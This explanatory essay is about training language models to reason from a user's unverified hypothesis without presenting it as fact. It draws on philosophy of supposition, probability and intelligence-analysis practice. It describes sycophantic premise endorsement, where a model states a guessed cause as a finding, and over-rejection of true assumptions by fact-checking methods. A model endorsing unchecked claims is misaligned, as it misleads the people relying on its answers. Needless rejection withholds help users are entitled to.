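# Training language models to hold hypotheses without endorsing them

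## What it means to reason from a hypothesis without endorsing it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. People often bring a chatbot an unchecked idea, such as a guess at a diagnosis, a date for an old letter, or a hunch about a software bug, and ask what follows from it. A hypothesis, in this sense, is a claim that someone brings to a conversation and that nobody has verified there. To suppose a hypothesis is to treat it as true for a stretch of reasoning without committing to its truth. To endorse it is to present it as true in one's own voice, either openly or by building on it without marking it as unverified.

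People often suppose things without endorsing them, as in contingency plans, police work and proofs by contradiction. It is less clear whether developers can train a language model to do this reliably. This matters in practice because people can easily mistake an answer about what follows from a hypothesis for an answer about whether the hypothesis is true.

### One message, four replies

A manager at a subscription business writes to a chatbot: "Customers left because of the March price rise. Which of them should we try to win back first?" Customers did leave, but the manager is guessing at the cause, and nobody has checked it.

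A model might adopt the claim: "Price drove these customers away, so start with those whose bills rose most in March. Offer them the old rate for six months, and call the largest accounts first." The manager can act on this the same afternoon. But if the guess is wrong and the customers left because of late deliveries, the company will give them discounts while the deliveries stay late. The reply also states the cause as fact, so a colleague who is later forwarded a copy will take it for a finding.

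Or the model might dispute the claim: "Nothing here shows that the price rise caused the departures. Customers also leave because of poor service or a rival's offer. Find out why they left before you contact anyone." This protects the company from a misdirected campaign. But the manager still does not know whom to contact, and may have had good grounds for the claim, such as an exit survey, without mentioning them.

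A model that challenges assumptions by default can reject many true ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested methods for catching false assumptions in questions and found that those that caught more false assumptions also tended to reject more true ones. When they asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge assumptions behind questions about cancer, with no documents to consult, it classified 93 of 100 false assumptions correctly but only 38 of 116 true ones. Of 100 real chatbot questions that they labelled by hand, about 13 rested on a false assumption. At that rate, simply answering the question scored best overall. They attribute the wrongful rejections to fact-checking steps that reject whatever they cannot confirm. Such a step could not confirm the manager's claim, because the evidence for it is in the company's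 own records.

A third option is to hedge every sentence: "Price may possibly have played some part, though other factors could matter too. You might perhaps consider contacting customers who may have been sensitive to price, although this might not work in every case." None of this is false, but the manager can do very little with it. It gives the important doubt, about the cause, the same weight as the trivial doubt about whether any given customer will respond. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, treats deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty when they are meant to placate people or avoid controversy. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) also counts it as a failure when a user's mistaken belief turns a model's correct answer into an uncertain one, even though the model has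 adopted nothing false.

The remaining reply answers on the supposition and says so: "Supposing the price rise drove them away, I would start with long-standing customers whose bills rose most and who left soon afterwards, since a lower price gives them the most reason to return. I am assuming this cause and have not confirmed it. To test it, you could compare customers whose price rose with those on fixed contracts, whose price did not. If both groups left at about the same rate, price is probably not the reason and this is the wrong list." The manager gets a list, a warning about what it depends on, and a check that someone could run in an hour. The reply is longer, though, and a manager in a hurry may read only the first sentence. The model also has to find a test that could show whether price was the cause, which is harder than writing "this may need further investigation".

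Published company norms leave room for this last reply. OpenAI asks its models to "clarify assumptions and uncertain details". Anthropic holds that a model does not deceive when it answers accurately within a framework that is clear from context. For example, when asked what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The manager's case fits this norm less well. Someone who asks about a tarot card can see the framework and can ask separately whether it works, but the manager appears to believe the claim and so won't understand that the answer only assumes it unless the reply says so.

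### Three requirements

The behaviour that the supposing reply illustrates breaks down into three requirements, each of which a researcher could test.

The model has to reason well from the hypothesis. One test is to compare its answer with the one it gives when the manager reports that a sound exit survey confirmed the cause. The choice of customers should be no worse when the cause is only supposed. Another test is to swap the cause, since a model that returns the same list for a different cause has not used the hypothesis. If the manager blames late deliveries, for example, the list should change, perhaps to the customers with the most delayed orders.

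The reply also needs a visible status mark: wording or structure that shows whether a claim is supposed, supported, confirmed or withdrawn. A single clause or a heading such as "If price was the cause" can do this. One test is whether someone who has not seen the manager's message can tell from the reply whether the cause is an established fact. The adopting reply fails this test, and the hedging reply in effect fails it too, because it marks every sentence and so does not distinguish the status of one claim from another.

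Finally, the hypothesis's status should change only with evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) offers a useful standard. It uses the term in-context updating for a model's revising its answer in light of information supplied in the conversation, and it judges each revision by the support available at the time, whatever the truth later proves to be. A well-supported revision can still turn out to be wrong. Suppose the manager writes, three messages later, "As we've established, price drove them away." The manager has given no new evidence, so a model that now drops the word "supposing" has failed, even if the price rise was the cause. If the manager instead returns with the fixed-contract comparison, the status should move up or down according to the result, and a model that keeps repeating its original caveat has failed too.

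### How an unstated claim enters a conversation

The manager's first sentence states the cause openly. Claims are often less explicit, as in the question "Which of the customers we lost to the March price rise should we win back first?" Here the cause is a presupposition, a claim that a question or request takes for granted without stating it.

Presuppositions are common in ordinary speech. "China has stopped stockpiling metals", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), takes for granted that China used to stockpile them. Presuppositions are usually detected by turning the sentence into a question or a denial and checking whether the assumption remains. Someone who asks "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" asserts nothing about the past, but still appears to assume the earlier stockpiling. The manager's question also contains an assumption, which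 remains in place whichever way it is answered. A respondent who says "Don't chase the customers you lost to the price rise" takes the cause for granted just as much as one who provides a list of names. To challenge the assumption, the respondent has to address it directly instead of answering the question as asked.

Most of the time, nobody should object to a claim that a speaker takes for granted. Listeners usually let the unstated claim pass into the conversation, which the philosopher David Lewis called accommodation in 1979. The linguist Craige Roberts quotes the rule in *Accommodation in a language game*. If someone says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, the presupposition comes into place at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits. For example, a person might turn down a meeting by telling a near-stranger, "I have to pick up my cat."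 The speaker has never mentioned owning a cat, but the stranger accepts that they have one and continues the conversation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accommodation works when the new information is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. The existence of a cat is easy to accept. The manager's question presupposes a reason the company lost its customers, which is far more contestable, but nothing in the question's grammar marks the difference.

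Ordinary language also lets a speaker use such a claim without endorsing it. "The knave stole the tarts" presupposes that there is a knave, but "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" does not, because the if-clause supposes a knave only for that sentence. "Supposing the price rise drove them away, start with..." works in much the same way.

Language models also accommodate, and they do so more often when they can use the claim. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four small open models arithmetic word problems and attached to each question a premise that the problem did not support. Some premises supplied a number to calculate with ("Given that Jones sells each of them for $3"), and others supplied nothing usable ("Given that Jones was born in Ohio"). Given the premise about Ohio, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information,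 but given the invented price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without comment. Across the models, usable premises lowered the rate of flagging a question as unanswerable by 8 to 30 percentage points. The manager's claim is usable in the same way, since it gives the model a way to sort the customers.

Madiraju points out that nobody had told the models to reject premises in the question, so computing $42 is also legitimate reasoning from a stipulated price, and not necessarily a sign of gullibility. The difficulty is that a model that supposes the price and a model that believes it both print "42", so a reader can't tell them apart unless the output marks the price as supposed or believed.

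Stronger models also have the problem when the claim is false. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as they stood in December 2025. The models left 26 to 42% of false presuppositions unchallenged, and they did worse as the wording grew more insistent, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations.

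Scores like these need some care when a claim is unchecked rather than known to be false. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes a typical grading instruction, which gives 1 to a reply that challenges a false presupposition and 0 to one that accepts it and continues as if it were true. The grader receives the correct information along with the question, but no such correction exists for the manager's claim. The scale also has no separate score for a reply that continues while showing that it is only supposing the claim is true.

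### Where helpfulness becomes sycophancy

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it accommodates a user's beliefs or preferences at the expense of sound judgement. In the best-studied form, factual sycophancy, a model that would otherwise reject a false claim moves towards it because the user made it. The adopting reply is not factual sycophancy, because the model has no independent knowledge of why these customers left and so has no better answer to abandon.

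In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a wider definition of sycophancy with three necessary conditions. The user must express or imply a belief, preference or self-image; the reply must shift towards it; and the shift must damage what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or by expressing more certainty than the evidence allows. They argue that a reply isn't sycophantic simply because it agrees with the user or contains a factual error. Proceeding as if a premise were true can count as a shift, even if the reply never expresses agreement. They call one variety premise endorsement, in which a model accepts a questionable assumption and builds on it.

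Their example resembles the manager's case. A job applicant writes, "The interview went well, so I am obviously the strongest candidate," and asks whether to request the top of the salary band. One reply agrees that the applicant is clearly the strongest and recommends the top figure. The other says that a good interview does not prove this and suggests weighing the market range, the applicant's experience and the employer's expectations. Only the first reply meets the third condition.

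By this rule, the adopting reply in the manager's case is sycophantic. The supposing reply is not, because it goes along with the claim in order to answer but keeps the uncertainty in view. Li and colleagues therefore draw their boundary roughly where the status mark separates the two replies. But their rule tests for a fault, so a reply can pass without being much use, as the disputing reply does. Even the answer they approve for the applicant never works out what being the strongest candidate would justify asking for, which is part of the first requirement.

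The boundary is also somewhat blurry in practice. Three annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, applied the conditions to 48 invented exchanges. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.72 on whether a reply had damaged epistemic integrity, 0.64 on whether it had shifted towards the user, and only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue. They agreed best on the judgement that matters most here, which is mildly encouraging. But real conversations may well be harder to label, since these exchanges were synthetic and 14 of the 48 were meant as clear cases of sycophancy.

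### Two ways to train a model

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on questions with false presuppositions, mixed with ordinary questions so that it could still answer those. To teach a model to reason from a hypothesis without endorsing it, a developer might collect thousands of messages like the manager's and pair each with a reply like the supposing one.

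In preference training, people, or a model of their judgements, compare alternative replies, and the language model is trained to give the kinds of reply that rate more highly. This can teach whatever raters reward, even if nobody intended it. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier findings that replies affirming the user earn higher ratings, which rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. A rater as hurried as the manager might well prefer the reply that adopts the hypothesis.

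### Four views

People hold four broad views about what a model should do with the manager's message. One is that supposing is different from believing, as philosophers have long argued, so a model can reason from the price rise without committing to its truth. Another, drawn from intelligence analysis, is that the model should explicitly mark the assumption and say what would overturn it. Advocates of correction reply that the model should address a doubtful premise before anyone builds on it, because readers remember the plan and forget the caveat. Sceptics about the training itself argue that pressure against sycophancy also makes models less responsive to information they should use. The strength of each view depends on facts about models and their users. If models cannot tell supposing from asserting, the philosophical distinction may be sound but doesn't describe anything they do. If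 the "unverified" label fades over a long conversation, marking is much less useful and the case for early correction is stronger. The sceptics are right to the extent that training can't produce the behaviour without making models stubborn or contrary. And if users make no better decisions with a marked hypothesis than with an unmarked one, the extra words in the supposing reply don't help the manager.

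## The case that supposing is a different act from believing

People often reason from claims they think are false. Palmira, in *Reasoning simplifying attitudes*, gives the example of someone working out whether a logical formula is a tautology (a formula whose form alone guarantees its truth). The reasoner believes it isn't, and to prove this, they assume that it is and work forward until they reach a contradiction. They rely on the assumption throughout the proof without believing it. If relying on a claim committed people to its truth, this reasoner would be contradicting themselves, and mathematicians would have to give up one of their most common forms of proof.

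The same point supports the view that a model can reason from the manager's hypothesis without endorsing it. The model can work out which customers to win back if the price rise drove them away, without taking a position on whether it did. Peterson (2017), in *On Supposing, Imagining, and Resisting*, also observes that people can suppose almost anything with minimal effort, even that a contradiction is true, and that supposing rarely stirs the feelings and desires that imagining does. Experiments on whether people believe a claim more after supposing it concern a side effect of supposing, so they don't settle what supposing commits anyone to.

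Many philosophers say a person accepts a claim when they use it as a premise in a given context, for action or inquiry, whether or not they believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether supposing is a kind of acceptance or something weaker, and the answer affects how far a model can go with a hypothesis before it is doing more than supposing.

### Treating a claim as true for a reason

Robert Stalnaker gives the widest account. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) says that to accept a claim is to treat it as true for some reason, and so to ignore, at least for a while, the possibility that it is false. The simplest reason is that one believes it. But a scientist may accept a claim to simplify a problem, a court may presume innocence out of fairness, and a planner may assume a flood to prepare for one. All three can do so while realising that the claim may be false. Belief and supposing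 for the sake of argument are therefore different kinds of acceptance.

Stalnaker uses acceptance to define the common ground of a conversation, the background that its participants jointly take for granted. A claim is common ground when everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Only the first condition involves acceptance, and the rest involve belief. This is because people can communicate using a claim they all know to be false, but only if they know that they are all relying on it.

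In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, but Bob knows that the man's glass contains Perrier. The drink doesn't matter to what Alice is telling him, so Bob may let the mistake pass and still learn something true about the right man. He then accommodates Alice's assumption without believing it. The example doesn't quite justify a model letting the manager's claim pass in silence, though, because the whole list of customers depends on the cause of the departures.

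The definition also leaves out why each participant accepts a claim, which the manager needs to know. If the manager believes that price drove the customers away and the model only supposes it, both accept the claim, and each can correctly believe that the other does. The claim is then common ground between them, even if the manager wrongly thinks that the model believes it too. A status mark shows the manager that the model is only supposing it.

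Swanson's *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition* quotes an earlier passage in which Stalnaker separates supposing from asserting. Someone who supposes a claim means to add it to the common ground only temporarily and doesn't present it as something they believe, so nobody can fault them if it is false. While the supposition lasts, however, it changes the conversation just as a successful assertion would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, Stalnaker holds that once listeners accept an assertion, its content joins the common ground and they presuppose it from then on. Anyone who joins after the word "suppose" will therefore find it hard to tell a supposition from a settled fact.

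The difference between supposing and asserting is clearest in sentences that people can suppose but cannot sensibly assert, such as "It's raining and I don't accept that it's raining." Swanson points out that anyone can suppose this and usefully conclude that, in that case, they won't look for the umbrella and will get wet. The manager could likewise say "Suppose price drove them away and we don't believe it," and conclude that the company would then probably keep the higher price and lose more customers.

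Swanson identifies a puzzle. Someone who supposes that it is raining and that they don't accept that it is raining has temporarily accepted that they don't accept it. But they also know that they are supposing rain, which on Stalnaker's account is a way of accepting it, so they accept two contradictory claims. Swanson's solution is that people keep the content of a supposition separate from their awareness of having made it. They accept the content in order to reason from it, and accept that they are supposing simply because they have noticed it. Their earlier beliefs stay available inside the supposition, since otherwise they would have nothing to combine it with. A model likewise needs to use its information about customers and discounts when reasoning from a supposition, while still treating it as only a supposition.

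### Accepting a claim in order to act on it

L. Jonathan Cohen drew a sharper line between belief and acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Alston quotes his definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. To believe a claim p is to be disposed, when one considers the matter, "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p". To accept p is to make it one's policy, within some context, to reason and act from p as a premise, "whether or not one feels it to be true that p". People can choose their premises but not what they feel to be true, so the manager could decide this afternoon to plan on the price rise being the cause, but could not decide to believe it. Cohen also held that belief comes in degrees whereas acceptance is all or nothing, and that accepting premises commits people to accepting whatever they see follows from them.

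Alston keeps most of this but does not count supposing as acceptance, because accepting a claim means regarding it as true. In Alston's example, the captain of a football team's defence thinks it most likely that the other side will run the ball straight up the middle, and positions the players accordingly. The captain accepts that this is the coming play without feeling sure of it. If the captain had adopted it only as a working hypothesis to guide the line-up, without taking a stand on whether it was true, Alston would not call that acceptance.

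Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, also denies that acceptance is mere supposition or pretence. Bratman focuses on action, where practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant. This is part of a theory of planning in which people with limited time make partial plans and fill in the details later. Each plan must be consistent with their beliefs and their other plans, which rules out some options.

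This suggests a practical difference between supposing and accepting. A manager who supposes that price was the cause learns whom to call if it was, while one who accepts it for this quarter's campaign briefs the sales team, spends the budget and stops considering an apology for late deliveries. The supposing reply leaves the manager to decide whether to accept the claim, whereas the adopting reply in effect decides for them without mentioning that there was a choice. The difference matters even more if the model can act for itself, for example by emailing the offers. Once it sends them, it has relied on the claim in Bratman's sense, even if its covering note contains the word "supposing".

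Some of the disagreement is about words, since Stalnaker uses "acceptance" for a broad family of attitudes and Bratman uses it for one member of that family. But Bratman and Alston also separate acting on a claim from reasoning from it, which Stalnaker's definition doesn't do. Reasoning from a claim doesn't commit a person to its truth, but acting on it commits them to bearing the consequences if it turns out to be false.

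### Researchers who argue for what they do not believe

Will Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes people who go much further than supposing a theory and still do not believe it. In the main example, an entomologist called Ellie studies a moth with brilliantly coloured wings. Like most of her colleagues, she thinks, on balance, that the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. But few people are working on a rival theory that moths use the colours to signal to each other, so she takes it up. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though away from work she admits that she doesn't believe it. Fleisher considers her an excellent researcher, because a field in which everyone pursued only the most likely theory would miss things.

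Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement, using the word in a technical sense for a researcher's lasting commitment to a theory within a field. Fleisher sets seven conditions. The researcher is disposed to assert the theory, feels obliged to defend it, uses it as a premise, shapes a research programme around it, sticks with it despite contrary evidence, does not know it to be false, and does all this to promote healthy inquiry. Supposing shares only one of these features, the use of the claim as a premise. Someone can suppose a claim they know to be false, as in a proof by contradiction, but cannot endorse it in Fleisher's sense.

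Ellie's case shows that even strong public commitment can exist without belief, but not that a model may assert the manager's hypothesis. In a follow-up paper, *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher distinguishes two uses of assertion in research. Researchers make some assertions to advocate a theory and invite others to attack it. They make others to report evidence, such as a DNA test result, and these must meet a much higher standard because colleagues rely on them. Fleisher's real example is the biologist Greger Larson, who co-wrote a paper stating that archaeology and genomics "reveal" that dogs were domesticated twice, and later put his confidence at 7 out of 10. Specialists can read such a sentence as part of a debate. A manager who reads "Price drove these customers away" has no debate in mind and will probably take it as a report of evidence.

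Even in research, some critics worry that asserting a theory one merely endorses is insincere, and *A Defense of Endorsement* responds to that worry. Researchers can also avoid it by hypothesising, conjecturing or guessing instead. According to *Speech acts, attitudes, and scientific practice* (2012), these are not assertions, because scientists commonly propose and investigate a hypothesis without believing it or committing themselves to it. On that view, scientists already have a recognised way of doing what the supposing reply does.

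### Suppose, derive, discharge

Logicians have turned supposing into an exact procedure. In natural deduction, a way of writing proofs that stays close to ordinary argument, anyone may suppose a claim P at any point without giving a reason. They then derive consequences from P and what they have already established. When they reach a consequence Q, they can discharge the supposition, which means they stop relying on P and write "if P then Q". They have then asserted this conditional, but neither P nor Q.

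Here is a short proof about the manager's customers, some of whom were on fixed contracts that the March price rise did not affect.

```
1 | If price was the cause, few fixed-contract      premise
  | customers left.
2 | If few fixed-contract customers left, most      premise
  | of the lost customers had a price rise.
3 | | Price was the cause.                          supposition
  | |------------------------------------
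4 | | Few fixed-contract customers left.            from 1 and 3
5 | | Most of the lost customers had a              from 2 and 4
  | | price rise.
6 | If price was the cause, most of the lost        from 3 to 5,
  | customers had a price rise.                     discharged
```

The inner vertical bar is a scope line. It runs beside every line that depends on the supposition, from the supposition itself until it is discharged. Lines inside the scope may use lines outside it, which is why line 4 can use premise 1, but lines outside may use lines inside only through a discharge. If someone added a line 7 that relied on line 5, a reader could spot the mistake without knowing anything about customers, because line 5 has two bars and line 7 would have only one. A second supposition made inside the first, for instance that a rival will match any discount, would get a third bar.

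The discharged conditional can also count against the hypothesis. If the company's records show that half of the lost customers were on fixed contracts, then line 6 implies that price was not the cause. So someone can suppose a claim, reason from it and then reject it, which would be odd if supposing it meant accepting it as true.

Ordinary prose has no scope lines to show which sentences depend on a supposition. "Supposing" opens one, but English has no standard way to mark where it ends, even three paragraphs later. A colleague who copies line 5 out of the proof can copy the bars too, but copying "start with long-standing customers" out of the supposing reply leaves the supposition behind. "If price drove them away, start with long-standing customers" is safer because the sentence includes the condition. A model could therefore imitate the last step of the proof and state its main recommendation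 as a conditional, even if it has already written "supposing" at the top.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey connected supposing with "if" in a footnote published in 1931. As Swanson quotes it, when two people argue about "If p will q?" and both are unsure about p, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. In 1968 Stalnaker developed this into a procedure for judging conditionals, which philosophers call the Ramsey test. You add the if-clause hypothetically to your beliefs, make whatever other changes are needed to keep them consistent, and then consider whether the main clause is true.

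The middle step is the difficult one. A model might have been told that the price rise applied only to new customers and that the customers who left were all old ones. To suppose that the price rise drove them away, it has to set aside one of those facts or find an indirect explanation, such as old customers leaving because they expected to be next. Logic alone does not determine which it should do. Swanson, who calls this "a tough nut to crack", deals only with suppositions that fit what the reasoner already accepts. A model that reasons from the manager's claim will often face suppositions that conflict with what it accepts, and the user may want to know which facts it set aside.

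Philosophers also disagree about how well the test works. In *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro*, Nolan (2022) discusses Timothy Williamson's view that people judge conditionals mainly by supposing the if-clause, and that this method often leads them to wrong judgements. Nolan develops an alternative in which people's existing views about the conditional guide what they take to follow from the supposition. On either account, someone who asserts "if P then Q" has not asserted P.

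### The same distinction with probabilities

Few practical hypotheses lead to certain conclusions, so the manager's question really needs probabilities. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Say that the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 that price was the cause. A discount would win the customers back with probability 0.8 if price was the cause and 0.1 if it was not. Inside the supposition, then, the chance that the discount works is 0.8. The overall chance has to take in both possibilities, each weighted by its credence:

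0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31

Both figures are correct, but only the 80% assumes that price was the cause. A model that tells the manager "A discount has an 80% chance of working" has presented that figure as the overall chance. For someone whose credence in the price explanation is x, the overall chance is 0.1 + 0.7x, which is 0.8 only when x is 1. The model has endorsed the hypothesis by omitting the condition, so a reader who checks the reply sentence by sentence for a false claim about the cause will not find one.

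The slip can reverse a decision. If the campaign costs £20,000 and brings in £40,000 when it works, a probability of 0.8 gives an expected gain of £12,000, whereas 0.31 gives an expected loss of £7,600. On these figures the manager should not run the campaign yet. But it would be worth paying up to £3,600 for a test that established the cause, because there is a 0.3 chance that the result would justify a campaign with an expected gain of £12,000. The fixed-contract comparison in the supposing reply would take only an hour of someone's time.

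A model may have no basis for the 0.3, since the evidence about these customers is in the company's records. But if it knows a lot about discounts, it can still be fairly confident of the other two numbers. It can then say that the discount has about an 80% chance of working if price was the cause and about a 10% chance if it wasn't, and let the manager judge how likely it is that price was the cause. This is the probabilistic counterpart of discharging a supposition. The reply needs both numbers because the manager can't work out the overall chance from the 0.8 alone.

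People regularly ignore possibilities, often harmlessly. In an example that Palmira takes from Julia Staffel, someone wants to know how likely rain is at a tennis match that will be in New York (credence 0.48), Boston (0.48) or Los Angeles (0.04). The chances of rain in those cities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. The full calculation gives 0.772. Ignoring Los Angeles and rescaling the other two credences gives 0.8, which is close enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella. The manager's case has the same structure, but the ignored possibility has a credence of 0.7 instead of 0.04.

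A model can make the same mistake in words. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, connect numerical and yes-or-no judgements through the Lockean thesis, on which a person should believe a claim exactly when their credence in it reaches some threshold above one half. They also adapt the thesis to suppositions. With a threshold of 0.75, "the discount will work" is acceptable on the supposition that price was the cause, but far from acceptable without it. A model that writes "the discount will work" after a page of reasoning from the hypothesis has therefore repeated the 0.8 mistake.

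### "If it is so" and "if it were so"

So far, supposing that price was the cause has meant asking what to expect if it turns out to be so. We can also suppose something by asking how things would be if it were so, which can give a different answer. Eva and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Ernest Adams. If we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, since Kennedy was certainly shot. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. In the first case, which is in the indicative mood, we work out what we would believe on learning that the claim is true. In the second, which is subjunctive, we judge how things would have gone.

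Each kind has its own rule for probabilities. For an indicative supposition S, the standard rule is conditionalization, which gives any claim X the credence

c(X | S) = c(X and S) / c(S), provided that c(S) is above 0.

It discards the possibilities in which S is false and scales up the rest, keeping their proportions. For a subjunctive supposition, Eva and colleagues use a rule called imaging, which David Lewis proposed in 1976. It assumes that every possible world in which S is false has a single closest world in which S is true. Each world where S is true keeps its probability, and each world where S is false passes its whole probability to its closest counterpart:

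c_S(w) = c(w) + the total credence of the worlds where S is false and whose closest S-world is w.

The two rules give different results for the manager's customers. Assume the customers certainly left, because of either the price rise (probability 0.3) or late deliveries (0.7), but not both. Now suppose that the price rise did not drive them away. If it was in fact the cause, then deliveries were on time, so the closest world without that cause is one where the customers stayed.

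| Possibility | Credence at the start | After conditionalization | After imaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price drove them away | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Late deliveries drove them away | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Nothing drove them away, and they stayed | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the manager asks "If it wasn't the price, what was it?", conditionalization correctly answers that it was certainly late deliveries. Imaging is the right method for "If it hadn't been for the price, would they still be with us?", and it gives a chance of 0.3. If a model used conditionalization for the second question, it would report no chance that the customers would have stayed, and the manager would conclude that the price rise hadn't caused any of them to leave. If it used imaging for the first, it would report a 0.3 chance that customers who have already left are still there.

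This matters because a model can mark a supposition clearly and still reason badly by working out the wrong kind. Wording is only a partial guide, since Eva and colleagues note that grammatical mood doesn't always match the kind of supposition. "Suppose we never raised the price" could introduce either kind, and the model has to work out which one the manager means from the rest of the message. Imaging also requires a judgement about which world is closest, which the formula doesn't supply. A different manager might think these customers were restless and would have left by summer anyway.

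The distinction also appears in yes-or-no theories of belief change, which Eva and colleagues compared with the numerical ones. They found conditions under which conditionalization agrees with the standard theory of revising beliefs on learning something new, and conditions under which imaging agrees with a theory of updating beliefs when the world changes. They found no conditions under which conditionalization agrees with the updating theory or imaging with the revision theory. Philosophers of decision dispute which kind of supposition people should use when weighing their own options. Evidential decision theorists use the indicative kind, which treats an option as something one has learned, and causal decision theorists use the subjunctive kind.

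### Does a model need beliefs in order to suppose?

The people in these examples all have beliefs, which they set aside or hold back when they suppose. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so it isn't obvious that the argument applies to them.

One answer is that the argument depends on the model having beliefs. A model without beliefs would no more believe what it asserts than what it supposes, so the philosophical distinction would not separate the adopting reply from the supposing reply. The accounts also rely on mental states. For Cohen, acceptance is a choice to use a premise whatever one feels to be true. Stalnaker requires participants to believe that the others accept the common ground. Swanson's compartments are separate because a person has different reasons for accepting what is in them. On this answer, a model can suppose only if something inside it differs depending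 on whether it treats price as the cause because the evidence supports that or because the manager said so.

That requirement may be less demanding than it sounds. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, argues that belief is not a single phenomenon, and separates belief proper from "holding true", which can occur without understanding. Palmira suggests distinguishing attitudes by their function. The mechanisms that form and revise a belief serve to get at the truth, whereas those behind an acceptance let the reasoner treat a claim as true for whatever purpose they have. Researchers could in principle look for this difference inside a model without first settling whether it has a mind.

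The other answer is that the argument needs only a consistent practice of asserting. The scope line in a written proof marks which steps depend on a supposition, and a proof-checking program can enforce the rules for discharging suppositions without believing anything. Fleisher contrasts two philosophical theories of assertion, the second of which leaves room for this. The first defines assertion by the rule that you should assert only what you know. If a model knows nothing, it either breaks this rule whenever it states a fact or never asserts at all. The second defines assertion by its effect of updating what the participants in a conversation take for granted. The adopting reply has that effect on the manager whatever is going on inside the model.

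Mitchell Green, the philosopher who wrote *The Status of Supposition* (2000), has a general view of speech acts that also supports this answer. Green argues that kinds of speech act, such as assertion, develop as institutions that help speakers achieve social aims, including passing on information. People learn them from one another, as they learn how close to stand or when to speak in a conversation. If supposing is also such an institution, a model supposes when it correctly follows the conventions for supposing.

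To play it correctly, the model would have to use the hypothesis while the supposition lasts and state its results as conditionals, not just write the word "supposing". If the manager then asked whether price was the cause, it would have to answer from the evidence. It would also have to reserve unmarked statements for claims it has support for. If it states guesses as facts elsewhere, the manager can't learn much from the occasional "supposing", because leaving the word out doesn't show that a claim is supported.

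The practice answer is enough for the manager's purposes, since the manager sees only what the model writes. But a practice observed in past conversations may fail in new ones. An internal difference between supposing and asserting would give developers some reason to expect the practice to hold, so tests of whether models draw the distinction matter even to someone who doesn't care whether models have beliefs. Stalnaker's requirement of belief also applies to the manager, who certainly has beliefs. The manager has to know that the price rise is only a supposition, and can learn this only if the reply makes it clear.

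## The case for marking assumptions as intelligence analysts do

Intelligence analysts often advise people who must act before anyone can establish the facts. Partly for this reason, their agencies regulate what analysts write. An analyst who relies on an important assumption must state it and explain what changes if it is wrong. A reviewer can then check the document without knowing what the analyst believes.

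Applying this view to the manager's message doesn't require settling whether a language model has beliefs. The reply only has to state the assumption about price, the evidence that would overturn it, the advice that depends on it, and the other explanations. Supporters also expect that writing these down will improve the reasoning, because someone who has to list alternatives may think of one they would otherwise have missed. But a procedure could make assumptions easy to see without making conclusions more accurate.

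### How the techniques spread

The approach draws heavily on the work of Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer argued that analysts tend to judge a hypothesis by the evidence that fits it, and that they hold on to it even when that evidence turns out to be unreliable. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Heuer proposed writing down hypotheses and evidence in a fixed series of steps that colleagues could follow and question. Agencies call such procedures structured analytic techniques.

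According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1993 to 1996, promoted "linchpin analysis", which required analysts to state the assumptions their arguments depended on. Nearly all of the agency's analysts and their managers took a course on the new standards in 1996 and 1997.

Use of the techniques grew after the failures of the following decade. Inquiries into the attacks of September 11, 2001 focused mainly on poor cooperation between the CIA and the FBI. The commission on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction blamed the analysis directly, concluding in a passage quoted by the research organisation RAND that analysts "were too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". By 2016, the Defense Intelligence Agency was teaching four techniques to every new analyst and the Marine Corps had a set of 28 for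 the battlefield, according to Artner, Girven and Bruce's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. Police analysts have had their own standards since 2004, and their professional association, IALEIA (2026), has extended them to other intelligence and security work.

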